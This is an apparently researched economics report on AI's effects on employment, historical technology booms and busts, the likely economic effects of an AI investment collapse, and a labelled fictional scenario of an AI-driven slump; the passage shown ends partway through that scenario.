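Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found no clear decline in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how large a decline such studies could have missed. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation whose workers did a tenth of their work with AI would have lost about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

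Meng and Chen compared this benchmark with the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They repeated the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison of more and less exposed occupations and calculated the largest effect still statistically compatible with the data. For the same occupation, it was a loss of 3.9 percent. In a second comparison, it was 4.5 percent. The finding of "no clear effect" is therefore compatible with no displacement, but also with employers having already cut jobs to match every hour saved. These numbers are rough, because the researchers chose some of their methods after seeing the results and assumed that each hour of AI use has the same effect in every occupation. Even so, AI has saved perhaps 2 percent of working time, and researchers can't reliably detect so small a change in employment with current data.

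That makes it impossible to tell yet whether AI's effect is small or has just begun. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has displaced 1 percent of workers. This could be half of an eventual 2 percent or a twentieth of an eventual 20 percent. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a κ of 0.25 in both cases, the totals after four more years would be 1.5 and 2.5 percent. That one-point difference would be hard to see among the ordinary ups and downs of employment. After eight years, the totals would be 1.8 and 5.6 percent, and the difference would be obvious, but by then many of the displaced would have been looking for work for years.

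French data suggest that much of AI's effect could still be ahead. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in the year. Of those with 20 or more employees, 67 percent used generative AI, but only 31 percent of the users had seen any productivity gain. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it is too early to determine the total effect, because the record is short and firms' use of AI is still modest.

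Better data on how many hours each occupation works with AI would help, as Meng and Chen point out, particularly if they included AI that works unattended. Another sign to watch is whether the gap spreads from beginners to experienced workers, which it had not done by June 2026. New work will be harder to detect than lost work, so even if AI eventually creates as much work as it destroys, the statistics will probably show the losses first. Payroll records show within months that firms have stopped hiring junior programmers, but these studies sort people into existing occupations, and *New Frontiers* could count new job titles only after the Census Bureau had added them to its index.

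## Why did technology investment booms end in busts, and why were some busts worse?

Investors can lose most of their money on a technology that works. Many people who invested in Britain's railways in the 1840s were ruined, yet the lines they paid for became the backbone of England's rail network. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites an academic study of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000, which found that 37 came with a bubble. Most of those technologies spread anyway. The harm to people who hadn't invested varied enormously. A bust in American electronics shares in the 1960s barely affected the economy, whereas the bust that began in 1929 led to the Great Depression.

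### American canals

The Erie Canal, which New York began in 1817, was so profitable that other states borrowed to build canals of their own. Cranmer (1960), in *Canal Investment, 1815-1860*, estimated that US canal investment rose from $3.5 million in 1835 to $14.3 million in 1840 and then collapsed to about $1 million in 1843. Governments supplied nearly 70 percent of the money in this cycle. Modern reconstructions put national output at very roughly $1.5 billion in 1840, so canal investment at its peak was only about 1 percent of output.

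The states' debts were much larger than that suggests, because they also borrowed for railways and banks. By 1841 they owed $198 million (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath 2004, *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*). In 1841 and 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying. New York kept paying, because when it started building it had set aside two taxes to cover the interest. Pennsylvania defaulted after borrowing more to pay the interest on its earlier loans, in the hope that tolls would eventually cover it.

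Wallis and colleagues show that most states hadn't expected much canal revenue by 1841, so disappointing tolls are not a good explanation for the defaults. Western states were relying on rising land values to bring in more property tax. In Wallis's account, which Sylla summarises in *Jackson and Biddle Exonerated?*, the banks that sold the states' bonds were unable in 1839 to hand over the money they had promised. The states stopped work, land values collapsed, depositors ran on the frontier banks, and the defaults followed. An older account by the economic historian Peter Temin puts more of the blame on the Bank of England, which doubled its interest rate between mid-1838 and late 1839.

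Canals belonged mostly to states, so there is no useful share index for them. But Advisor Perspectives' *Small Change and The Depression of 1837-1843* (2021) reports that shares in the long-line railroads, the other new transport technology of the time, fell by three quarters between 1835 and 1843, and that commodity prices fell by half between 1836 and 1844. Scholars disagree about what happened to output. Wallis's *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* (2001) describes four years of deflation and depression. Temin calculated that real output rose between 1839 and 1843, even though investment fell sharply. Sylla, in *Financial Disturbances and Depressions* (1991), accepts that Temin may be right about a country that still lived mostly from farming, but thinks trade and industry went through a severe depression.

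Some of the canals were useful for decades, but others never opened. Indiana owed $13.1 million, $9.5 million of it for a network of canals, turnpikes and railways. The state completed little of that network, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Railways then took much of the canals' traffic. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a similar risk for today's language models, which a better kind of AI could replace.

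### British railways

Estimates of the size of the British railway mania differ. According to The Economist, investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of GDP between 1844 and 1847, while Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026) puts the peak of railway investment at about 7 percent. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) compiles yearly figures from modern scholarship, which show that both estimates can be right. The table gives these figures as shares of GDP.

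| Year | Railway investment | All investment | Railway revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 1.0% | 5.9% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2.4% | 8.6% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 5.2% | 11.9% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 7.3% | 14.6% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 5.7% | 12.2% | £1,833 |
| 1849 | 4.2% | 10.2% | £1,890 |
| 1850 | 2.5% | 8.8% | £1,918 |

The larger figure almost certainly covers investment of every kind, including houses, ships and factories, and The Economist presumably used a slightly different estimate of GDP. Railways account for about two thirds of the increase. A third figure, 15 to 20 percent of GDP, is a total for several years of railway building. Spending in the three busiest years, 1846 to 1848, comes to 18 percent of one year's GDP. The right number for comparisons with other booms is 7.3 percent.

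Railway shares fell by about two thirds from their peak. Charlotte Brontë, who had invested in the York and North Midland line, wrote at the end of 1849 that shares issued at £50 had once reached £120 and now stood at £20. The Economist says British unemployment doubled. The money value of output fell by 12 percent between 1847 and 1850, but consumer prices fell by 28 percent, so the volume of output may well have grown.

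The railways were not the only cause of Britain's financial crisis and recession. *Crisis Chronicles* (2015) says that a harvest failure forced Britain to import food, which drained gold from the Bank of England and led the Bank to tighten credit. Food prices then fell in the spring of 1847, which caught out commodity speculators and set off one of the worst financial crises in British history. *Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) attributes the recession to plunging capital spending. That can only be a partial explanation, though railway building fell by nearly 5 percent of GDP in three years, which must have put a great many people out of work.

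Britain had 2,148 miles of railway in 1844 and 6,621 in 1850. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856.

### Why builders overshoot

Parliament approved 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several more years. Share prices peaked in 1845 and spending in 1847, and the new lines' accounts came later still. For most of the boom, investors therefore had no revenues from the new lines to check the forecasts against.

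Rivals were also building for the same customers. Suppose traffic between two towns would bring in £100,000 a year after running costs, and a line costs £1 million. A single line earns 10 percent, as good as the dividend that Brontë's railway paid in its best years. If three companies see the same opportunity and all of them finish, each earns about 3.3 percent, barely more than British government bonds paid at the time. No company has to make a silly forecast for this to happen. Each only has to assume that the others will give up or lose. (The BIS, an organisation of central banks, models the AI investment race as a contest of this kind.)

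Rising share prices seem to confirm the forecasts, though they may be rising only because more people are buying. Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s had also seen an earlier one succeed. Shares fell when the 1830s mania ended in 1837, but the lines did well once they opened, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the mania was profitable for investors. By 1844 the people who had warned against railways looked foolish. Odlyzko thinks this experience misled investors in the second mania, who ignored reliable evidence that there would not be enough traffic.

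Campbell and Turner checked investor records for *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* and found very few gullible amateurs. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. If these findings are right, expertise does little to stop people from overinvesting in a boom, and the confidence of people who run AI companies is weak evidence that they have avoided this mistake.

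Booms often end when money gets scarcer. The Bank of England tightened credit before the crises of 1837, 1839 and 1847, and the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1999–2000. In 1873, American railroads had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Spending doesn't stop at once, however. British railway companies spent £13.1 million in 1850, as much as in 1845, because they could earn revenue only from the lines they finished.

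### The 1920s

The American boom of the 1920s rested on electricity and cars, but investment in them is hard to separate from other investment. Private investment in 1929 was $16.2 billion, or 16 percent of national product, according to national accounts reprinted in *US Financial Crisis 1931 supplement*. That includes houses, shops and stocks of unsold goods. Business equipment, the category nearest to the new technology, came to $5.6 billion, or about 5 percent of national product, though this excludes factory and power station buildings.

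By 1932 total private investment had fallen to $1.0 billion and the Dow Jones share index had lost 89 percent of its value. Between 1929 and 1933 output fell by about 30 percent and employment by about 25 percent (Cole and Ohanian, 1999, *The Great Depression in the United States From a Neoclassical Perspective*). Unemployment reached roughly a quarter of the workforce.

Most economists attribute the Great Depression to bank failures, falling prices and the gold standard. Disappointment with electricity can't explain a collapse on that scale. Electricity remained useful, and factories kept the layouts that electric motors had made possible.

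### The dot-com and telecoms boom

In the late 1990s investors paid very high prices for internet companies with little or no profit, while telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable for the traffic those companies were supposed to create. US business investment in computers, software and communications equipment peaked at 4 to 5 percent of GDP in 2000. The long-distance fibre networks alone cost about $100 billion, or 1 percent of a year's GDP. The Nasdaq index, which contained most of the technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

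The US economy hardly shrank in the dot-com bust. S&P Global's *Bubble Trouble* (2025) reports that output fell by 0.3 percent from peak to trough and that unemployment peaked at a little over 6 percent. Investment took 11 quarters to return to its earlier level, and exports dropped by 12 percent, but consumers kept spending more each year. The fibre laid during the boom was far more than the internet needed then. Years later it carried streaming and video calls, mostly benefiting people who had not paid for it.

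| Boom | Peak investment, share of GDP | Fall in share prices | Output and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US canals | about 1% (1840) | 75% (long-line railroads) | Output may have risen, but trade and industry were depressed |
| British railways | 7.3% (1847) | about 67% | Output uncertain, unemployment doubled |
| US electricity and cars | about 5% for all business equipment (1929) | 89% | Output down 30%, employment down 25% |
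| US dot-com and telecoms | 4–5% (2000) | 78% | Output down 0.3%, unemployment a little over 6% |

The size of an investment boom is a poor predictor of how severe the bust will be. Spending on equipment in 1929 was about the same share of the economy as spending on information technology in 2000, and stock prices fell by similar amounts, but output fell about a hundred times as much after 1929 as it did after 2000.

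### Did every boom end in a recession?

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) compared AI with these same four booms. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* states that each ended when investment reversed, "inducing economy-wide recessions". The chart next to this claim shows only investment, so it can't support the part about recessions. Two of the chart's four lines also include investment outside the technology, since one shows all investment in Britain and the other shows all private fixed investment in the United States.

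The committee that dates American recessions counted one from March to November 2001, though the United States narrowly avoided a recession by the other common definition, two successive quarters of falling output. Output fell 0.3 percent, far less than the 4 percent fall after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment reached 10 percent and investment took 23 quarters to recover.

The claim that the bust induced a wider downturn is doubtful for the canals. If Temin is right, output grew, and canal building was too small a part of the economy for its collapse to cause a national recession on its own. The British case fits better, though the harvest was a second cause. The 1930s fit best, but even there "inducing" overstates the role of the bust, because so much else went wrong.

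The choice of cases also matters. The BIS left out Britain's railway mania of the 1830s, which paid off, and the electronics bubble of the 1960s. It also left out bad ones, such as the American railway bust of the 1870s, which The Economist calls the longest slump in American history. That label is questionable, since Sylla describes 1873–79 as a time of steeply falling prices and rapidly growing output. A fairer summary is that investment in the technology nearly always falls hard after a boom, while the effect on the rest of the economy ranges from negligible to catastrophic.

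### What made some busts worse

A technology bust becomes severe when it spreads beyond the technology and its suppliers to people who had nothing to do with either. Between 1929 and 1932, US national product fell by $45.1 billion in current prices. Falling investment directly accounted for about a third of that, and falling consumer spending for nearly two thirds. In 2001–02, by contrast, consumer spending grew by 2.5 percent a year.

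Debt is one reason losses spread. Suppose a company builds a $100 million network that turns out to be worth $50 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole $50 million loss. If they put in $20 million and banks lent $80 million, the shareholders lose their $20 million and the banks lose $30 million. If the banks keep $1 of their own capital for every $10 they lend, they would then have to raise new capital or cut lending by $300 million, and most of the borrowers they turned away would have no connection with the network.

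The British railway bust of the 1860s was about as large in money terms as the one in the 1840s, but the losses were concentrated among banks, which cut new lending and deepened the downturn. Odlyzko identifies the 1866 collapse of Overend, Gurney, a big London finance house, as the turning point. In the dot-com crash, by contrast, shareholders bore most of the losses. Bondholders of heavily indebted telecoms companies lost a lot of money too, but according to S&P Global the crash never put major financial institutions at risk. Rapid cuts in interest rates and taxes also helped limit the damage.

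The 2008 crisis did not involve a new technology. American households had borrowed against their homes, and banks held much of the debt. Output fell more than ten times as far as in 2001. How a bust affects borrowers and banks therefore seems to matter more to its severity than whether the boom was in computers or houses.

A bust does less harm when shareholders rather than banks bear the losses, but mainly if each shareholder can afford the loss. Individual shareholders paid for nearly all of Britain's railways in the 1840s. The bust still hurt because they had put in a far larger share of national income than dot-com investors did, and for many middle-class families the investment was a large part of what they owned. Brontë wrote that the railways had left many people "deprived almost of their daily bread".

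The state of the banks before the bust also matters. Sylla compared 19th-century American financial crises and found that long depressions followed speculation in several assets at once, such as cotton, land and state bonds in the 1830s. In 1857 the bad investments were mostly securities of a few western railroads, and the economy soon recovered. In the 1890s between a quarter and a third of American railway mileage went into receivership, farmers were deep in debt, and unemployment reached 12 to 18 percent.

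How long the assets stay useful affects the recovery more than the crash. Track and cable that last for decades can find customers later, so society can still benefit from them even if the investors lose money. Japanese electronics firms in the 1980s, by contrast, spent heavily on plant that, in The Economist's judgement, mostly served no useful purpose. But durability also delays new investment after overbuilding. If a network is twice as large as it needs to be and lasts for thirty years, there is no reason to build another for a long time. Equipment that wears out in five years needs replacing earlier, so orders return sooner if there is demand.

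The Economist also cites the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner, who argue that bubbles do more harm when politicians start them than when a technology does, because political encouragement makes investors move as a herd. Japan's property bubble of the 1980s fits this pattern, and the canals may too. But the distinction is hard to apply, because every British railway needed an act of Parliament and the state governments that backed canals were copying one that had worked.

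There have been too few busts to say how much each factor contributed, especially because the factors tend to occur together. Heavy borrowing, for example, usually leaves banks exposed. Still, the comparison between 1929, 2001 and 2008 clearly suggests that debt and banks' exposure to it affected the severity of the busts more than the size of the technology boom did.

### Perez's theory of crash and recovery

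The economist Carlota Perez offers a more hopeful account of busts in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides modern history into five technological revolutions, starting with the mechanised cotton mills of the 1770s and ending with the microprocessor in 1971. Each takes about half a century to spread, in two periods called installation and deployment. During installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology, build its networks faster than anyone can use them, and drive share prices far above what profits justify. A crash then discredits the financiers and pushes governments to reform. During deployment, which begins after a turning point of uncertain length, established firms use the cheap infrastructure to spread the technology through the whole economy, and more people share in the gains.

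The British railways fit Perez's scheme well. The crash came in 1847, and from about 1850 the economy grew quickly and fairly smoothly for 25 years. Her scheme also places the crash of 1929 between the installation of mass production and the long boom after the Second World War.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that she fitted the stages after the event. The turning point lasted perhaps three years after 1847 but about fifteen after 1929, a period that included a world war. A golden age should have followed the dot-com crash, but the 2008 crisis came instead, and Perez later treated the two as parts of one long turning point. That may be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if a stage can be lengthened whenever the next one fails to arrive. Electricity also fits her stages poorly. She places it in the revolution that began in 1875, but its largest effect on American factories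 came in the 1920s, in the middle of the installation period for cars and oil.

Her description of how financiers overbuild and later users benefit doesn't depend on the dates, and the fibre-optic cables support it. The theory is much less useful for forecasting AI, because the forecast depends on whether AI is a revolution of its own. If it is, AI is still being installed and the crash lies ahead. If AI is instead a late product of the computer revolution, the crash came in 2000 and the present boom could be part of deployment.

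## What would a collapse in AI investment do to the economy?

A collapse in AI investment would hit shareholders within days and most other people only after several quarters. The later losses would reach shops, builders and borrowers with no connection to AI.

### From disappointing revenue to lower spending

AI companies are spending now because they expect large sales later. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an IMF review of 14 deals made since 2023, in which investors and lenders put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. If an AI developer's sales fall short, it may be unable to keep its commitments, and its suppliers would then have to lower their own forecasts. This could happen even if AI eventually pays off. In 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026),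 which retells a Wall Street Journal report, Georgieva says people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and may pull out when it doesn't raise productivity at once.

Share prices would react within minutes of a bad quarterly report, before anyone had cancelled a data centre. Borrowing makes such falls steeper. A fund with $100 from its investors might borrow another $100 to hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the fund holds $180 of shares and its investors' stake drops to $80. To keep its holdings at twice that stake, it has to sell $20 of shares the same day, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, puts US funds that use leverage at about $200 billion. That is small next to the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds, but hedge funds have also borrowed heavily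 to buy shares, and many of them have crowded into chip makers.

New financing would become scarce within days or weeks. This matters more than it would have a few years ago, because in 2025 AI companies began to need more money for investment than their businesses brought in. By mid-2026 they accounted for 41 percent of that year's new borrowing in the US market for risky corporate bonds, excluding bonds that only replaced old ones. Much of their existing debt, however, runs for more than ten years, so few borrowers would have to repay it in the first months of a bust.

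Data-centre cancellations would take quarters to show up in investment spending. A company that has nearly finished a building will usually complete it, as British railway companies did with their lines, and cut spending on projects it hasn't started. Suppliers could still lose a lot of business. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest data-centre operators to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By June 2026, they expected more than $1 trillion. If investment only returned to the December forecast, suppliers would lose over 40 percent of the spending now expected that year.

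Household spending and bank lending would probably react last. Shareholders cut their spending over a year or two, as they realise the loss will last. Lenders become more cautious as borrowers miss payments, which may not be due for months. Governments could also face higher borrowing costs, because bond investors are counting on AI to raise growth and make public debt easier to service.

### Why companies may be building too much

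*The AI investment race*, a 2026 BIS working paper, gives a reason to expect disappointing revenue even if forecasts are sensible. It models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. Each company considers what it gains by investing more, but not what its rivals lose.

Suppose, in a simpler case than the paper's model, that three companies have 10 data centres each, and the 30 centres together earn $30 billion a year. One company builds an eleventh. The extra supply lowers the price of computing, so total revenue rises only to $30.3 billion. The builder now has 11 of the 31 centres and collects about $10.75 billion, a gain of $0.75 billion, but $0.45 billion of that comes from its rivals. If the new centre costs $0.6 billion a year to own and run, the builder profits from it even though the industry as a whole loses money on it. The rivals have the same incentive,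 so all three keep building.

In the paper's baseline, which the researchers call conservative, this race pushes investment to about 1.5 times the efficient level. If demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more computing when it gets cheaper, investment rises to about three times the efficient level, because an extra data centre then takes almost all its revenue from rivals. Returning to the efficient level would mean cutting investment by a third in the first case and two thirds in the second. The cut could be deeper for a while, since companies that already own too many data centres have little reason to build more.

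Debt makes the bust worse because AI hardware is specialised. The natural buyers of second-hand AI chips are other AI companies, which would also be short of money in a bust. If a company with $100 billion of chips needs $20 billion to repay a loan, it has to sell a fifth of them at full price. At half price it has to sell two fifths, and the extra sales lower the price for everyone else. In the model, the losses from these forced sales grow with debt.

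Circular financing adds another link between the companies. According to Landymore, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to provide another $105 billion towards a data centre for it. OpenAI is also one of the biggest customers for Nvidia's chips, so if it ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose part of its investment and a large customer at the same time. According to the paper's analysis of these links, stress at one company can spread to others, especially if a few companies are at the centre of the network. The race to commit money early and get ahead of rivals also makes a bust more likely.

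The model's data come from company accounts and disclosed deals, so they omit anything companies haven't disclosed, and the Bank of England warns that complex borrowing arrangements are making it harder to tell who would bear the losses. The model may therefore understate how fragile the industry is. But it assumes that only a few dominant positions are worth winning, and companies would have less reason to race if many suppliers could profit from AI. The efficient level of investment also depends on how productive AI turns out to be, which nobody knows yet, so "50 percent too much" is a result of the model, not a measurement of the data centres. The finding that companies are investing too much seems much more reliable than the 50 percent figure.

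### What the IMF and the Bank of England calculated

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that falling AI investment and technology shares could take 0.4 percentage points off global growth that year, as fnnews (2026) reported. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, charted how different scenarios, including three about AI, would change the level of GDP. The figures below come from 葛 (2026), *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan.

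| Scenario | What happens | World GDP compared with the IMF's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI raises productivity by 0.8% within ten years, with two thirds of the gain in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029, almost 1% in the long run |
| Bottlenecks | Asian hardware suppliers can't keep up, US inflation rises by 0.4 points and US interest rates by about 0.7 | 0.2% higher by 2029 |
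| Market correction | AI disappoints, US shares fall by 20% and finance becomes harder to get | 1.1% lower by 2028 |

In the correction, GDP ends up 1.8 percent below the baseline in the United States and 1.7 percent below it in Asia. The 凤凰网 article gives a different figure for the world, a reduction of up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028 growth. That figure measures growth in a single year rather than the level of GDP, and "up to" may refer to the bad end of a range. The 1.1 percent figure is safer because Igan gave it herself and 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) also reports it. The IMF does not call the correction a forecast or say which scenario is most likely.

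GDP could fall 1.8 percent below the baseline without a recession. AP reports that the IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027. If baseline growth were the same in 2028, a loss spread evenly over the two years would slow growth to about 1.4 percent a year. If the whole loss came in one year, growth that year would drop to about 0.5 percent. Output would still grow in both cases, though unemployment would probably rise. The baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the 1.8 percent includes only losses beyond those from that moderation.

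Asia would lose almost as much as the United States because it makes so much of the hardware. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, and the export boom has hidden weak consumer spending in several Asian countries. AP reports that 32 countries now account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April. Georgieva warns that losses could also spread around the world because so many investors own AI assets in other countries.

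A scenario by Bank of England staff assumes a much larger fall in share prices. US shares lose 45 percent over six quarters, about as much as the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost after the dot-com boom. The gap between the interest rates that companies and governments pay widens by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weak. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, even though AI companies make up a much smaller part of the British stock market. About half of the fall in output comes from more expensive credit and 36 percent from lower share prices.

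AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500's value. If other shares held steady, AI shares would have to fall 90 percent to bring the index down 45 percent, so in practice the scenario requires other shares to fall too. That is plausible, because the Bank finds that US shares look expensive even without the 30 most affected by AI. A 40 percent fall in AI shares alone would be enough to produce the IMF's 20 percent fall in the index.

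The most reassuring part of the Bank's assessment is that British banks have already passed stress tests that cover damage on this scale. In the analysis, British and American government bonds also trade normally throughout. The consequences could be more serious if investors doubted governments' ability to carry their debts. The Bank thinks it has become more likely that several weaknesses in the financial system will cause trouble at the same time, so the risk to government bonds deserves more attention than a scenario about AI shares alone can give it.

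### A rough estimate for the United States

Some economists attribute about one percentage point of US growth in 2025 to AI investment. The contribution to GDP is smaller if much of the money is spent on imports. AP reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on chips and other equipment from Asia, investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so GDP rises by only $30 billion. If the full point of growth counts investment without subtracting imports, and 70 percent of the spending went on imports, the contribution would shrink to 0.3 points.

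The 70 percent import share is an assumption, which the estimate below also uses. If only half of the spending went on imports, the contribution would be 0.5 points, and cancelling data centres would reduce US output by correspondingly more.

"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, estimates that people spend about 3.2 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. American households own very roughly $60 trillion of shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts, and US GDP is about $32 trillion a year. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by the news site ifeng (凤凰网), expects US spending on data centres and related infrastructure to average 3.6 percent of GDP a year until 2032. The table combines the IMF's fall in share prices with an investment cut of a third, and the Bank of England's fall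 with a cut of two thirds. These cuts would undo the over-investment in the two versions of the BIS model.

| | Milder bust | Harsher bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | 20% | 45% |
| Share wealth lost by households | $12 trillion | $27 trillion |
| Yearly fall in household spending, share of GDP | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Yearly fall in AI investment, share of GDP | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Part of the lost investment that would have gone on imports | 0.8% | 1.7% |
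| Total hit to US GDP | about 1.6% | about 3.4% |

The milder estimate is close to the IMF's 1.8 percent partly by luck. The table leaves out tighter credit and reduced spending by people who lose their jobs, both of which would make the hit larger. It also leaves out interest-rate cuts and the share of household spending that goes to imports, which would make it smaller. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is an average that includes future years, so AI investment today may well be lower than that figure.

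In both columns, falling share prices reduce US output more than three times as much as cancelled data centres do. Much of the direct loss from cancelled orders would fall on chip and server makers in Asia, and Americans would feel the bust mostly through losses on their shares. This main finding doesn't depend on the exact amount of investment, but it does depend on the import share and on the 3.2 cents. If people cut their spending by only half as much, the total in the milder case would drop from 1.6 to about 1 percent.

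The loss would also depend on how far the fall spreads beyond AI shares and on how much of the boom people financed with debt. Borrowers who bought at the peak still owe the full amount after prices fall, so they may have to cut their spending by much more than 3.2 cents for each dollar they lose.

### The share-price falls of October 2026

In October 2026, AI-related shares fell and some AI companies found it harder to raise money. 凤凰网 reports that semiconductor shares dropped in the week of the IMF's October meetings as investors worried about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, also lost value. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed plans to sell shares to the public.

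In these events, share prices fell and finance became scarcer, which are the first steps of a bust. They can't show whether a larger fall in AI shares would damage the economy, because the later steps take quarters to develop.

Even a large effect on spending would be hard to see at first. If all the shares households own fell in value by 10 percent, households would lose $6 trillion, and their annual spending would eventually be lower by about 0.6 percent of GDP. Only a small part of that drop would come in the first quarter, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Official estimates of GDP also come out only after a quarter has ended.

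Many shareholders were probably also still well ahead. The Bank of England notes that the Philadelphia index of chip makers rose by 97 percent between January and late June. If it had then stayed flat until October, losing a quarter of its value would still have left it almost 50 percent higher than at the start of the year. People who never got used to the gain may hardly change their spending when part of it disappears. A fall that lasted, or that took prices well below their level of a year or two earlier, would be a much better test of how falling share prices affect spending.

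### Do large cash reserves make a bust less likely?

Some people think the worry about debt is overdone because companies such as Google and Microsoft have far more cash than earlier builders had. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, says in the 凤凰网 article that the big data-centre operators entered this cycle with quite ample cash. The Bank of England's figures partly support this. Most of these operators have low debt and high credit ratings, and the five largest accounted for just 3 percent of outstanding high-grade US corporate debt at the end of 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also raised nearly $85 billion in the second quarter of 2026 by selling new shares, and it never has to repay that money.

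The big companies' cash makes large losses for lenders less likely, and earlier busts suggest that such losses matter a great deal. In the Bank's scenario, more expensive credit causes about half of the damage to the UK economy. If the big companies' strength kept credit from tightening at all, the loss might be nearer to 1.1 percentage points than to 2.2. That assumption is optimistic, because the scenario raises borrowing costs for companies in general, and cash held by Microsoft doesn't help other businesses, such as restaurant chains, refinance their loans.

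The protection is also shrinking. The operators' free cash flow, the money left after they pay for their investments, is falling, and analysts expect it to keep falling. More of the borrowing is now done through separate companies set up to own particular data centres. Whether an operator has to cover such a debt depends on the lease and any guarantee it has signed. The weaker companies, such as AI developers and firms that rent out computing, have no comparable reserves and depend on the big operators for orders, investment or both.

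Cash reserves do little to protect a company's shareholders or suppliers. A company with $100 billion in the bank can cancel a data centre as easily as one deep in debt, and its share price can fall just as far if investors lose faith in AI profits. Large reserves let it keep building longer after the first disappointing results. That could prevent a needless collapse if demand is merely late, but if demand never comes, the extra years of building would deepen the bust, since larger booms end in worse busts in the BIS model.

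## Could AI cause a slump by succeeding?

AI could also damage the economy by working as well as its investors hope. The argument for a displacement-led slump is that AI shifts money from well-paid workers' wages to profits, and the owners who receive those profits spend less of each extra dollar than the workers did.

The shortfall depends on how differently the two groups spend. Suppose 5 percent of GDP moves from people who spend 70 percent of any extra income to people who spend 30 percent. The first group cuts its spending by 3.5 percent of GDP and the second raises its spending by 1.5 percent, so demand falls by 2 percent of GDP. Shops and builders that lose those sales then cut back too. If each lost dollar of sales reduced spending in the next round by 50 cents, the total drop would be 4 percent of GDP.

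Five percent of GDP is about a twelfth of all wages, so this example already assumes a lot of displacement. It may also exaggerate the difference in spending, because the people whose jobs AI threatens first are often well paid, and well-paid people save more than average and own shares that may be rising.

The gap need not open at all. Firms can borrow the money that owners don't spend, and they put it back into circulation when they use it to build data centres. Lower interest rates encourage such borrowing, and governments can spend more or send people money. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts US data-centre investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which is larger than the 2 percent gap, though much of that money goes on imports. An investment boom could therefore hide a shortfall in consumer spending for years. The greatest danger would come after the boom, if firms stopped building but kept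 replacing workers.

### Citrini's memo from 2028

The best-known version of this argument is fiction. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the small investment-research firm published in February, takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. It describes itself as a scenario and not a prediction. Its main events are these:

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
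|---|---|
| October 2026 | Early layoffs have raised profits, and the S&P 500 index is close to 8,000 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US is in recession after two quarters of falling real GDP |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, the most since April 2020 |
| September 2027 | The software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan |
| November 2027 | Markets crash as regulators tighten the rules for life insurers |
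| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak |

The trouble starts in software, where AI makes programming so cheap that large companies can threaten to build their own tools. One company gets a 30 percent discount from its supplier just by making this threat. Suppliers that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers lay people off, because a customer with 15 percent fewer employees cancels 15 percent of its licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI.

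The layoffs then spread to other office work. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber on $45,000, and thousands of people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear they will be next. By CitriniResearch's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a fairly small number of job losses among them greatly reduces sales.

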